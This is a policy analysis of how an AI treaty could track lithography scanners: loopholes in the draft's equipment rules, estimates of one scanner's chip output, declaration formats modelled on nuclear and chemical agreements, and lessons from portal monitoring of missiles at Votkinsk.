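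Under the draft, no party may sell or transfer AI chipmaking equipment without authorisation, whether within a country or between countries. Approval requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If Aishengna's scanners counted as AI chipmaking equipment, the United States could therefore block their sale to SMIC, even though both companies are Chinese.

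Scher and colleagues give a good reason to be stricter about equipment than about chips. AI chips usually last only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. They worry about a state that joins the agreement, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the draft, a state must give 12 months' notice to withdraw. A state that built its own scanners could prepare for withdrawal without buying anything from abroad.

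If a company builds a scanner and keeps it, no sale takes place, so whether it needs approval under this rule depends on the meaning of "transfer". If the word means a change of owner, the company needs no approval. But the draft's rules on AI chips seem to use the word more broadly. Parties must announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, even a domestic one, and inspectors may watch it. If the word has the same meaning for equipment, a company would need approval to move a scanner from its assembly plant to its own fab.

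Even the broader meaning leaves a gap, because the company could assemble the scanner in the fab where it will run. ASML and Intel showed this is possible with the first commercial High NA machine. The modules would still have to be shipped there, but the rule might not cover them. Substrate, an American start-up that plans to build X-ray tools for its own fabs, could fall into the same gap without meaning to hide anything. Applying the rule when a tool is completed, as well as when it is sold or transferred, would close the gap.

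The distinction between AI and non-AI equipment also creates a loophole. Parties, and companies within a party, may freely sell each other equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips. A state could declare that an immersion scanner is for 28-nanometre chips and then use it for AI chips as well. The American Enterprise Institute paper suggests a better test for export controls, which is to classify scanners by measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture and overlay, and ignore what the buyer says it will make. A treaty could adopt the same test.

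The draft's limits on research might help a little. MIRI's guide includes methods of fabricating AI chips among the restricted subjects, which could cover work on a new kind of scanner. But the limits wouldn't cover a plant that builds copies of an existing design, because that isn't research. The simplest remedy would be to name lithography assembly plants in the annex to Article VI.

### What is one unreported scanner worth?

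A rough calculation shows how much a missing scanner could matter:

wafers a year = exposures an hour × operating hours ÷ exposures per wafer

The ASML-speed cases assume each scanner processes 275 wafers an hour, the low end of the American Enterprise Institute's range for common immersion models. They also assume it runs 92 percent of the year, the availability that SMEE claims for its dry scanners. The speed of the Chinese immersion scanners is unknown, so the slow case assumes 100 wafers an hour for half the year.

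Of the 80 or so layers in a 7-nanometre chip, about a dozen are so fine that an immersion scanner must expose each of them two to four times. With four exposures for each of those 12 layers and one for each of the other 68, a wafer needs 116 exposures. If the fab uses other tools for the coarser layers, the immersion scanner makes only 48 of them.

A standard scanner can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, and about 60 chips of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. The calculation assumes that 20 percent of them work, the lowest yield estimated for SMIC's harder 5-nanometre process. That leaves 12 usable chips per wafer. It also assumes that three of these chips do the work of one Nvidia H100, the AI chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing power.

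| | Slow scanner, all layers | ASML-speed scanner, all layers | ASML-speed scanner, finest layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures an hour | 100 (assumed) | 275 | 275 |
| Operating hours a year | 4,380 (assumed) | 8,059 | 8,059 |
| Exposures per wafer | 116 | 116 | 48 |
| Wafers a year | 3,800 | 19,100 | 46,200 |
| Usable chips a year | 45,000 | 229,000 | 554,000 |
| H100-equivalents a year | 15,000 | 76,000 | 185,000 |

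The two ASML-speed cases are consistent with the American Enterprise Institute's estimate that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 could support several million wafers of this class. At the rates in the table, 90 scanners would process between 1.7 and 4.2 million a year.

Even the slow scanner's output far exceeds the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which a group of connected chips must be in a declared facility. Four wafers would be enough to reach it. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low partly because 16 H100-equivalents would need about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft's ban begins. With 15,000 H100-equivalents, the same run would take about 19 hours if the chips worked together without losing efficiency.

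Baker's figure is a better test of whether a violation is serious. In his estimate of inspection costs, he assumed that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. He pointed out that Google trained PaLM, a large language model, on about 6,000 chips in two months. A year's output from the slow scanner is near the bottom of Baker's range, and the output in the last column of the table is above the top. Even a very poor scanner could matter, because one doing every layer would make fewer than 10,000 usable chips a year, before any conversion to H100s, only if it averaged fewer than about 11 exposures an hour, day and night.

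However, a state with one scanner would still need tools for etching, deposition and measurement, along with high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor) and a way to package the parts together. If that scanner did every layer, it would have to keep switching masks, and each breakdown would stop the whole line. A secret fab would probably have several scanners, and its output would depend on whichever tool or material was in shortest supply.

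Huawei's experience suggests that the numbers in the table are upper limits. Huawei aims to make 1.6 million logic chips in 2026. According to the table's last column, three ASML scanners could make that many, and China already has hundreds. Many of those scanners make other products, but low yields and shortages elsewhere must also be limiting production. One more scanner in a declared fab might therefore add very little to China's total output. An unreported scanner is dangerous mainly because it could equip a fab that nobody is monitoring.

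### Objections

Fabs are larger than assembly plants and probably easier to find. Wasil and colleagues expect satellites to help detect chip manufacturing from its appearance and heat. If inspectors could find every fab, they could count the tools there without needing to know where each one came from. Unlike assembly plants, fabs also contain evidence of chip production. An inspectorate that could watch only one kind of site should choose the fabs.

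But finding a building does not reveal what is happening inside. A state could put a secret production line in a factory that it says makes something else, or in a building much smaller than a commercial fab. Inspectors cannot search every factory in a large country. If the plant records show that three scanners are missing, inspectors at least know that there is something to look for and roughly how large a secret line could be.

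A state with a secret fab would also need somewhere to run the chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. A state that put all the chips from the slow scanner in one building might therefore attract attention, but it might avoid this by splitting them among 15 smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training could make it possible to spread a large run across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Searching for data centres is a useful second way to catch a violation, but it can only work after the state has made the chips.

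A more practical objection is that imported scanners matter much more at present. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines bought since 2024 are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. Aishengna's planned output for 2026 is less than 2 percent of that. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026), a Russian report, adds that Chinese toolmakers cannot yet meet domestic demand. An inventory of the imported scanners should therefore come first.

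Small output is also a reason to start counting early, because inspectors could visit five new scanners one by one. After several hundred had left the plant, they would have to reconstruct its past production from the company's own files. The balance may also shift faster if the MATCH Act passes. Critics of the bill warn that Chinese chipmakers cut off from maintenance could take apart, modify and copy their ASML scanners.

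Others might prefer to watch memory production, which would be a good additional check. Scher and colleagues note that two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, which all current kinds of AI accelerator need. But according to the American Enterprise Institute paper, logic chips are harder to replicate than memory or packaging. Aishengna's expected customers also include the memory maker CXMT, so the same plant could eventually help China overcome shortages of both logic chips and memory.

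Finally, new scanners take years to become productive, and the long validation on production lines is hard to do in secret. A state would therefore be unwise to hide its first few machines, because it would learn more by testing them openly at SMIC or another established fab. It could then hide later copies of a model that worked. This gives negotiators some time, but counting at the plant would need to start before it ships those copies.

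## What would a state have to declare?

A state would have to declare where its assembly plants are, which lithography tools they finish and where each tool goes. No treaty requires this yet, so negotiators would probably borrow from two agreements that cover other industries, the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Additional Protocol, states tell the IAEA more than basic nuclear safeguards require. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an article-by-article analysis of the American version, traces the protocol to the end of the Gulf War, when the size of Iraq's hidden nuclear weapons programme became known. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires states to report on ordinary chemical plants that could help to produce them.

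### What counts as an assembly plant?

The Additional Protocol identifies sites by their activities rather than by company name. Under Article 2.a.(iv), a state must report every site where any of the 15 activities listed in Annex I takes place. The first is the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes or the assembly of gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and the rotor tube is the thin cylinder that spins. Annex II defines the tube by its size and material, so a factory can't avoid being reported by calling its tubes something else. A tube meets the definition if its walls are 12 millimetres thick or less, its diameter is 75 to 400 millimetres, and it is made of steel, aluminium or fibre above a stated strength.

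A lithography treaty could use the same method. An assembly plant would be any site where people do one of these things to a covered tool:

- join its main modules into a complete machine for the first time
- rebuild it from its modules
- gather and test a full set of modules and send them elsewhere for assembly

The treaty would define the tools it covers by their measurable properties rather than by the buyer's stated purpose. These properties would be wavelength, aperture and overlay for scanners, and line width and speed for imprint and electron-beam tools.

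Zeiss's optics factory would not be an assembly plant under this definition, because it makes only one module of a scanner. But makers of projection optics should file their own reports, as makers of rotor tubes do, since every scanner needs a set and few companies can produce one. If an optics maker reports sending 25 sets to a plant that has finished 20 scanners, inspectors should find the other five sets in stock or in half-built machines. The duty should not extend to every part. Annex I covers the construction of hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, but the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) exempt the makers of the cells' windows and remote manipulators.

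A research institute with a single prototype is harder to classify. Under the Additional Protocol, a state declares research separately, describing the nuclear fuel research that it funds, authorises or controls and giving its location. The American forms also have a field for each project's stage, with options that include theoretical analysis and prototype. A lithography institute could file a similar form until its machine first exposes resist on a wafer. After that, the machine would go on the national list and the institute would count as a plant. The secret laboratory in Shenzhen would have to file at least the research form.

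The Protocol is more lenient about research without government involvement. A state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only in a few subjects such as enrichment. An AI treaty should not copy that rule, because it could let a start-up such as Substrate build its first working machine without appearing in any declaration.

A refurbisher can return a scrapped scanner to service or build one working scanner from the parts of several, so it should count as a plant if it takes machines apart into modules and rebuilds them. Annex I of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol sets a precedent by covering the upgrading of heavy water as well as its manufacture. Routine servicing at a fab should not count, because otherwise every fab that owned an immersion scanner would count as an assembly plant.

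Reassembling a finished machine at a fab adds nothing to the count. But if a machine is first assembled at the fab, as Intel's first High NA scanner was, the fab should count as an assembly plant until the work is done. Hot cells again offer a model, because builders often construct them at the customer's site. The state reports the construction and files a final declaration when it is complete. In Intel's case, the Netherlands would also have reported a full set of modules leaving Veldhoven, and the modules' serial numbers would have prevented double counting.

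Other scanners print the coarse wiring that connects finished chips inside a package, or the circuits in display panels. These scanners cannot print the fine layers of an AI chip, so there is little reason to count them. But their makers have the precise stages, alignment sensors and experienced assemblers that a finer scanner also needs. A similar problem arises under the chemical convention with plants that make certain organic chemicals outside its lists. Inspection guidance from the UK government (2016) explains that these plants still file declarations because they could switch to making other things. A maker of packaging or display scanners could likewise report its location and tool types once a year, without listing each machine.

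Small imprint and electron-beam workshops should be exempt from declaration below a set limit, or the inspectorate would spend much of its time on laboratory suppliers. The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility, in the text published by India's national authority (NACWC), leaves out facilities with a capacity below one tonne. For lithography, the limit should apply to the combined speed of all the tools a workshop builds in a year. Otherwise a workshop could stay exempt by building many slow tools.

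One wafer an hour would be a reasonable threshold for declarations. A workshop would reach it by building 24 electron-beam writers that each took a day per wafer. Routine inspections could begin at ten wafers an hour, roughly the speed at which a single tool doing every layer could make 10,000 usable chips a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same tenfold gap for one group of chemicals, which sites must declare at one-tenth of the quantity at which inspectors may visit (UK government, 2025). EUV and immersion scanners should have no lower limit.

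### What would go in the declaration?

The host state would file a separate entry for each plant, even if one company owned several. The fields below combine those in the nuclear and chemical agreements with a few added because each individual scanner matters.

| Field | Content | When to report |
|---|---|---|
| Location and owner | Address, coordinates, buildings, operator and parent company | At the start; changes within 30 days |
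| Tool types | Measured properties of each model | Yearly, and before a new model enters production |
| Capacity | Number of machines the plant could finish in a year | Yearly |
| Machines started | Serial number of each frame under construction | Quarterly |
| Machines finished | Serial numbers of the machine and its main modules; date of final test | Within five days |
| Machines scrapped | Serial number; what will happen to the main modules | 14 days ahead |
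| Machines stored | Complete machines and full sets of modules on site | Quarterly |
| Machines shipped | Serial number, date, recipient and exact destination | 14 days ahead |
| Planned output | Number of machines of each type for the coming year | 60 days before the year begins; additions five days before work starts |

Some of these fields reveal more than others, and negotiators might not agree to include them all. The minimum useful declaration would give the location of each plant and a list of every finished machine, updated quarterly. The list would give each machine's serial number and say whether it was in stock, scrapped or at a named fab. Serial numbers are needed because a state could otherwise show inspectors the same machine twice, and destinations are needed so that inspectors know where to look for machines that have left the plant. Capacity and planned output are less urgent,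 since they are mainly useful to other states as a warning that production is about to grow.

The first declaration would also have to cover machines the plants built before the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare every site that has made certain chemicals for weapons since 1946. A list of Chinese immersion scanners would be far easier to compile, because there should be only about 25 by the end of 2027 if Aishengna follows its reported plans. SMEE has been making older types of scanner for much longer, so its records could take more work.

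Yearly reports, which the nuclear and chemical agreements mostly rely on, would be too slow for finished machines. Under the Additional Protocol, a state sends its update by 15 May for the previous calendar year, so an item made in early January can go unreported for 16 months. By then, a scanner could have been installed and spent months printing AI chips. Reporting each machine within a few days would add little work for a plant that finishes one every two or three weeks.

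### What nuclear and chemical plants already report

Article 2.a.(iv) of the Additional Protocol is the closest existing rule. It requires a description of the "scale of operations" at each site that carries out an Annex I activity. The IAEA's non-binding guidelines suggest how to write this description and include a sample entry for an imaginary country. In the sample, a company called Rotating Machines Inc. can make about 200 rotor tubes and assembled centrifuges a year and made 20 in the reporting period. The entry also includes the company's address and building, and a warning that inspectors will face restrictions in some areas.

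The IAEA compares such entries with the rest of the country's nuclear programme, including its exports and imports. A state that made far more centrifuges than its declared plants needed would have to explain why. The sample company's 180 units of unused capacity are also useful information, but the guidelines let a state report production without capacity. A state also does not have to declare a factory that could make centrifuges but isn't making any. When production stops, the state files a final declaration and does not have to report again unless production resumes. A lithography treaty should keep idle plants on the list for as long as their test equipment remains in place, because they could restart quickly.

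The Protocol also gives inspectors limited means to check states' declarations. The IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2021) with Eritrea contains the standard text, under which the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically" verify the declarations. Inspectors can ask to visit a centrifuge workshop to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. There they can look around, take environmental samples and examine production and shipping records. If the state cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy them another way. States still sign up to these terms. Overheid.nl's *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Overeenkomst* (2025) contains them and covers the Caribbean parts of the Netherlands, though it had not taken effect by March 2026.

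In the United States, companies fill in the forms, following the government's *Report Handbook for Locations*. A centrifuge maker would enter activity code 1 on Form AP-5, tick a box to show whether the activity is new, changed, unchanged or finished, and give the building and rooms. It would also state its approximate production for the past year. Form AP-2 asks for the owner, street address, coordinates and a 24-hour telephone number, and a company official signs Form AP-1 to certify that everything is true. The package is due by 31 January. If nothing has changed, the company can send a one-form report that says so.

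This paperwork costs very little. According to the handbook, about 129 respondents would spend a total of 844 hours and $43,205 a year, or roughly six and a half hours and $335 each. A scanner plant would have more to report, but the burden would still be trivial for a company whose products cost millions of dollars each.

The rounding rule in Form AP-5 would be a serious flaw in a lithography treaty. Companies give exact figures only for fewer than ten items and round larger numbers, so 27 becomes 30 and 15,782 becomes 16,000. A plant that finished 24 scanners would report 20, leaving four unreported. Rounding matters less for centrifuges, because an enrichment plant needs a large number of them.

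The British version has a different gap. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2024) requires a description of the scale of operations only where the work involves links with the fuel cycle of a non-nuclear-weapon state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets Britain keep nuclear weapons, so the IAEA is mainly concerned with what British firms might contribute to a weapons programme elsewhere. Britain would not have to declare a workshop that made centrifuges purely for British use. If China or the United States obtained a similar exemption for lithography, it would leave out machines made for domestic use, which are the ones that leave no export records. Negotiators should expect powerful states to ask for such an exemption, because the British text is already in force.

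The Chemical Weapons Convention covers domestic trade better. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Under Schedule 2, the middle group, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a state to name each site and its operator, say whether each plant is dedicated to the chemical or makes several products, and give its capacity. The state also reports how much of the chemical the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and what it was for. If the site sold some within the country, the state must say whether the buyer was another manufacturer, a trader or someone else. It doesn't have to name the buyer, but a lithography treaty would need to require that.

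The convention also requires states to report planned activity 60 days before the year begins, and any activity added later at least five days before it starts. They must report past activity within 90 days of the end of the year. They file national totals as well, with imports and exports broken down by country, which other governments can compare with their own figures.

Inspections under the convention are more routine than under the Additional Protocol, though still modest. Schedule 2 sites above the higher threshold receive an initial inspection, followed by no more than two visits a year. Each visit lasts up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and the state gets at least 48 hours' notice. Inspectors check records to see whether production matches the declaration and whether any of the chemical is missing. They can also take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. Sampling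 would not show whether a scanner had been removed from a plant, so a lithography treaty would depend more heavily on records and on seeing the machines themselves.

### Checking the sums

Suppose a plant begins the year with three finished scanners in stock. By its own reports it finishes 20 more during the year, ships 17 and scraps one. Inspectors can work out how many should be left:

stock expected = stock at the start + finished − shipped − scrapped

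3 + 20 − 17 − 1 = 5

They visit at the end of the year and find four. They compare serial numbers with the list and see that number 19, say, is missing. There may be an innocent explanation. A clerk might have recorded the machine as finished while it was still on a test stand, or a lorry might have taken it away that morning.

The inspectors would next check the fabs' reports. If the fabs reported receiving 18 machines, including number 19, the plant failed to report a shipment and the state can correct the record. If they reported only the 17 machines that the plant listed, number 19 is still missing. Inspectors should also ask to see the remains of the scrapped machine, because a plant could describe a working scanner as scrap and send it to a secret fab.

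The Additional Protocol already matches exports in this way. The exporting state reports shipments of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery within 60 days. To hide a diversion, both governments would have to lie, or one would have to fool the other. If a scanner stays in the country where it was made, the same government submits both reports, so their agreement proves much less. Inspectors would have to go to the fab and read the serial number themselves. Installation can take months, so they might find the machine still in crates. The records should therefore distinguish machines in transit or under installation from those in use.

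A serial number on a metal plate is easy to copy. The declaration should therefore include the serial numbers of each machine's main modules, and the fab should report when it replaces a module. To pass off a second machine as a declared one, a cheat would then have to duplicate several numbered parts and keep inspectors from seeing both machines.

Unfinished machines need a similar calculation. If a plant had six under construction at the start of the year, began 22 more and finished 20, eight should remain. Finding only seven might mean that someone had moved a half-built scanner to another building to complete it there.

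These sums only catch a plant whose reports don't match each other or the machines on the floor. A plant that never reported a scanner and secretly shipped it out would still pass, so someone also has to count the machines independently.

### Why inspectors should check every machine

Inspectors often save time by checking a random sample. Under the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention published by the Federation of American Scientists, the secretariat randomly selects sites to inspect from those that make more than 200 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals a year.

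Sampling would also work for AI chips, where Baker's goal is to detect very large numbers of hidden or altered ones. If a state declared one million chips and 10,000 were missing, inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from the state's list and ask to see those chips. Each pick would have a 1 percent chance of selecting a missing chip, so the chance of finding at least one after n picks would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This passes 90 percent at 230 picks, which is fewer than one in 4,000 of the declared chips.

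If one of 20 scanners is missing, the chance of catching it is the share of machines that inspectors check, or n ÷ 20. To reach 90 percent, they must check 18. Even if two were missing, they would have to check 14. Random sampling works better for chips because a serious violation involves thousands of them, so even a small sample is likely to include some, while a single missing scanner can be a serious violation.

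By the same rule, inspectors would have to see 270 scanners in a fleet of 300 to have a 90 percent chance of noticing that one is missing. That would take far fewer than 270 visits, because one fab can hold dozens of scanners. At a plant that makes 20 a year, inspectors would have to check 18, so they might as well check all 20.

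## How could inspectors count the machines leaving a plant?

Inspectors could count scanners by living beside the assembly plant and checking every large object that leaves. American and Soviet inspectors began doing this at each other's missile plants in July 1988. Scanners would be harder to count than missiles because they leave the plant in crates rather than whole.

### Watching missiles leave Votkinsk

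The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Harahan's official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), puts the number at about 2,700. To check for new missiles, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter but not go inside. *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that no earlier agreement had put an arms plant under this kind of constant watch, so neither side had any experience of it.

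The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that counting was difficult because the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but the canister hid them. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, so inspectors outside the plant had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

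The inspectors ignored vehicles too small to carry a banned missile, and measured and weighed the larger ones. If a railcar was long and heavy enough, they could pass it through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which showed the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile at random and have the cap of its canister removed. Soviet officials could not predict the choice, so any attempt to hide an SS-20 risked discovery.

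According to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the American compound stood 50 yards from the plant's main exit, beside the road and the railway line. The daily work was simple and repetitive. Shifts of four watched the traffic around the clock, and inspectors patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter. They recorded their measurements on forms both sides had agreed on and combined them into a joint report each month.

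Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The United States did not assemble a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the two sides chose a former motor plant to give the Soviet Union an inspection right equivalent to the American one. The inspectors looked for anything at least as big as a Pershing II first stage, originally 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, and at first they used a measuring tape and a fixed rod. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week.

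Magna is a useful precedent for an AI treaty between China and the United States because the United States has no established scanner maker. If American inspectors watched a plant in Shanghai, China could ask in return to watch a factory that makes scanner modules, such as ASML's in Connecticut.

### The CargoScan dispute

CargoScan was not ready when the inspectors arrived, because Soviet engineers still had to put up its building and both governments had to agree on how the Americans would use it. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready in February, but the Soviet side disagreed. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), a memoir by the former inspector Justin Lifflander, describes Soviet worries that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel or reveal details of its design. Soviet officials also objected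 to storing the images on magnetic tape.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviet officials refused. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into an inspection building in the American compound, where they watched over it together for eight days while their governments talked. The plant faced late-delivery fines that reached $27,000.

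On 9 March the Soviet officials announced that the missile was leaving, and they opened the canister when the American commander asked. Inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, as an SS-25 should have. The railcar left without a scan, and so did two more that day. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, but Lifflander writes that the Americans called the incident an "ambiguity", not a violation. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without limiting what the scanner could measure. By the end of March inspectors were scanning missiles.

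Nearly 21 months therefore passed between the inspectors' arrival and the first routine scans. The visual check took the place of a scan for the missile that waited in the inspection building, but the treaty allowed only eight such checks a year. Negotiators of a lithography treaty could avoid a similar delay by testing the equipment and agreeing on the procedures before monitoring begins.

The dispute also ended quickly because neither government wanted it to grow. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, conclude that these treaties' joint commissions can solve technical problems when both sides want a solution, but fail when political leaders don't want one. The INF Treaty had such a commission, and an AI treaty would need one too, along with a rule for what happens to a scanner while the commission considers a dispute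 about it.

### What later treaties kept and dropped

START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed in 1991, continued the monitoring at Votkinsk and added a plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where American monitors stayed for only five months in 1995. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the main differences from the INF system. Each SS-25 and SS-27 missile now carried a unique identifier, which monitors recorded at the exit. They still measured and looked at every canister but could no longer demand an X-ray.

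The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out the exit procedure. At least 30 minutes before a large object reached the exit, an escort from the host state told the monitors whether it was, or contained, a missile covered by the monitoring. The escort then had to show that the missile was of the declared type, or prove that there was no such missile by letting the monitors measure the vehicle, weigh it or look inside. The checks stopped as soon as one ruled out a missile, which protected the plant's secrets because a lorry that was too small or too light never had to be opened. The escort could also offer an X-ray image of a closed container said to hold no missile, which explains why the annex mentions imaging although DTRA says that START did not allow it.

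Russia lost its right to monitor an American missile plant at Promontory, Utah, in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that production there had stopped. INF monitoring ended at Votkinsk and Magna the following month. From then on, only the United States had monitors at a missile plant in the other country.

New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped the monitoring altogether. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) notes that many analysts in both countries had wanted a new treaty partly to keep parts of START's monitoring system. But the Bush administration left Votkinsk out of its proposal in November 2008. When the Obama administration tried to restore the monitoring, Russia refused, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). The one-sided arrangement after 2001 may have contributed to the refusal. In place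 of monitoring, Russia promised to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch for it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) gives two reasons for the change. Both governments thought many of START's checks were too intrusive and expensive. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START, also said the monitoring dated from a time when Americans feared large stocks of spare missiles and launchers, and that this "has proven not to be a genuine worry". Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

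Neither part of the replacement would suit scanners well. A satellite might recognise a missile railcar, but a lorry carrying part of a scanner looks like any other lorry. Brooks's argument also depends on numbers, because a few extra missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, whereas a single unreported scanner could equip a secret fab. *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (Lewis, 2009) describes the original purpose of the monitoring as gaining some confidence that the other side was not preparing a breakout with missiles designed to be hard to find. That purpose is closer to what an AI treaty needs, since a scanner inside a secret fab would also be hard to find.

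### What the monitoring cost

No separate cost figure for Votkinsk seems to be public. Harahan reports that in 1988 American officials expected the whole INF inspection effort to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated that START would cost the United States $410 million to $1.83 billion at the outset and $100 million to $390 million a year afterwards, in 1990 dollars. It lists continuous monitoring of production plants as one reason START would be the most expensive of the five agreements it examined.

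The INF estimate works out to $300,000 a year per inspector, or $9 million a year for 30 inspectors, which is about $25 million in today's money. If they watched a plant making 20 immersion scanners a year, monitoring would cost $1.25 million per scanner, a little over 1 percent of the price of ASML's most expensive DUV machine. This estimate is crude because inspectors rotate and need support staff at home, but it suggests that money would not be the main obstacle.

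### Adapting the method to scanners

Nobody has tried portal monitoring at a lithography plant. Treaty parties have used most of the steps on missiles, but the rules for crates, spare parts and upgrades are new.

The host state would put a fence around the assembly halls, test stands, packing rooms and stores, and send all large cargo through one exit. Under START, monitors measured vehicles at the other road exits and sent any large enough to carry a monitored item to the main one. Inspectors at a scanner plant could do the same. To check the optics maker's reports, they should also record large modules coming in, which was unnecessary at Votkinsk.

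Inspectors at the missile plant in Magna, Utah, could ignore anything smaller than a rocket stage. A scanner ships in many crates, so no single crate would reach a limit based on the size of the whole machine. A limit low enough to catch every part would be just as useless, because the crates for Intel's first High NA scanner averaged roughly 600 kilograms, and plenty of ordinary factory freight weighs that much.

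A better approach would be to base the limit on a module that is hard to divide or replace and that every scanner needs exactly one of. The best candidate is the projection optics, whose makers would already file their own reports. Anyone who took a set apart to ship it in smaller boxes would have to realign it. Inspectors would check any crate big enough to hold the optics and let smaller ones pass.

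START contains a limited precedent for monitoring a component. At plants that made certain mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could check containers or vehicles up to five times a year for first-stage rocket motors with their nozzles attached. Those checks supplemented the count of whole missiles, whereas a count of lithography scanners would depend on the component.

Inspectors would need to know the dimensions of each model's optics. The host state could show them a packed set before the model enters production. New START used similar exhibitions for new types of weapon.

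Some plants may make both dry and immersion scanners. The two kinds can share a frame and many modules, so their crates may look the same, and inspectors would then face a version of the Votkinsk problem. Negotiators would have to find a feature that distinguishes the scanners as reliably as the length of the second stage distinguished the missiles, perhaps the diameter or weight of the lens. If they couldn't find one, they could agree to count every DUV scanner the plant makes.

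To tie each crate to one machine, the plant would give inspectors a packing list before the first crate leaves, with the machine's serial number, the contents of every crate and the serial numbers of the main modules. Inspectors would mark each crate with the machine's number and seal those holding main modules. START allowed only one missile in each container, and a similar rule should stop a plant from packing optics for two machines in the same crate. Inspectors would count the machine when its optics left, even if other crates followed weeks later. Otherwise a plant could keep a machine out of the count by holding back the last crate.

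This rule would also cover a machine that engineers first assemble at the fab, as ASML and Intel did with the first commercial High NA scanner.

A replacement set of optics looks exactly like the optics of a new machine. A plant could therefore ship a whole machine to a secret site one module at a time, reporting each module as a spare. It could also report the modules as parts for an upgrade, since engineers may replace several at once.

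The simplest method is to count every set of optics that leaves the plant as a new scanner until an old set comes back. Suppose a plant reports 20 new scanners and two spare sets of optics in a year, and inspectors see 22 sets leave. The count drops to 20 if two old sets return, but if only one does, the count is 21 and the plant has to show inspectors the other old set. Returned sets would stay on the list, because the plant could repair them and put them into another machine.

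Fabs do not want to ship out a broken part and then wait for its replacement, so the treaty could let named fabs keep a small stock of spares where inspectors could see them. A large stock would give the state a head start on a breakout, so the limit should be low, perhaps one set for every 20 or 30 scanners.

Opening eight random crates a year would do little at a scanner plant. Suppose the plant ships 20 scanners a year in 50 crates each, which makes 1,000 crates, or about 19 a week. (No crate count is public for the Chinese machines.) If 200 of those crates are large enough to hold optics but are declared as holding something else, and one contains an unreported set of optics, opening eight of the 200 at random has a 4 percent chance of finding it. Sampling fails here for the same reason it fails with a single missing scanner.

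Inspectors should therefore check all 200 crates, about four a week. They would weigh the crates, clear those that are too light, and look inside the rest. They would also confirm the contents of the 20 crates declared to hold optics, so the plant could not ship an empty crate under one scanner's number and later claim the machine had been lost or destroyed.

Opening a scanner crate is harder than opening a missile canister, because dust could ruin the optics if an inspector lifted the lid at the roadside. The missile plants had sheltered buildings where inspectors could examine sensitive cargo, and a scanner plant could have a small cleanroom at the exit. The inspectors would only need to see the sealed housing and read its serial number. Alternatively, they could watch workers pack the crate inside the plant, seal it, and check the seal at the exit.

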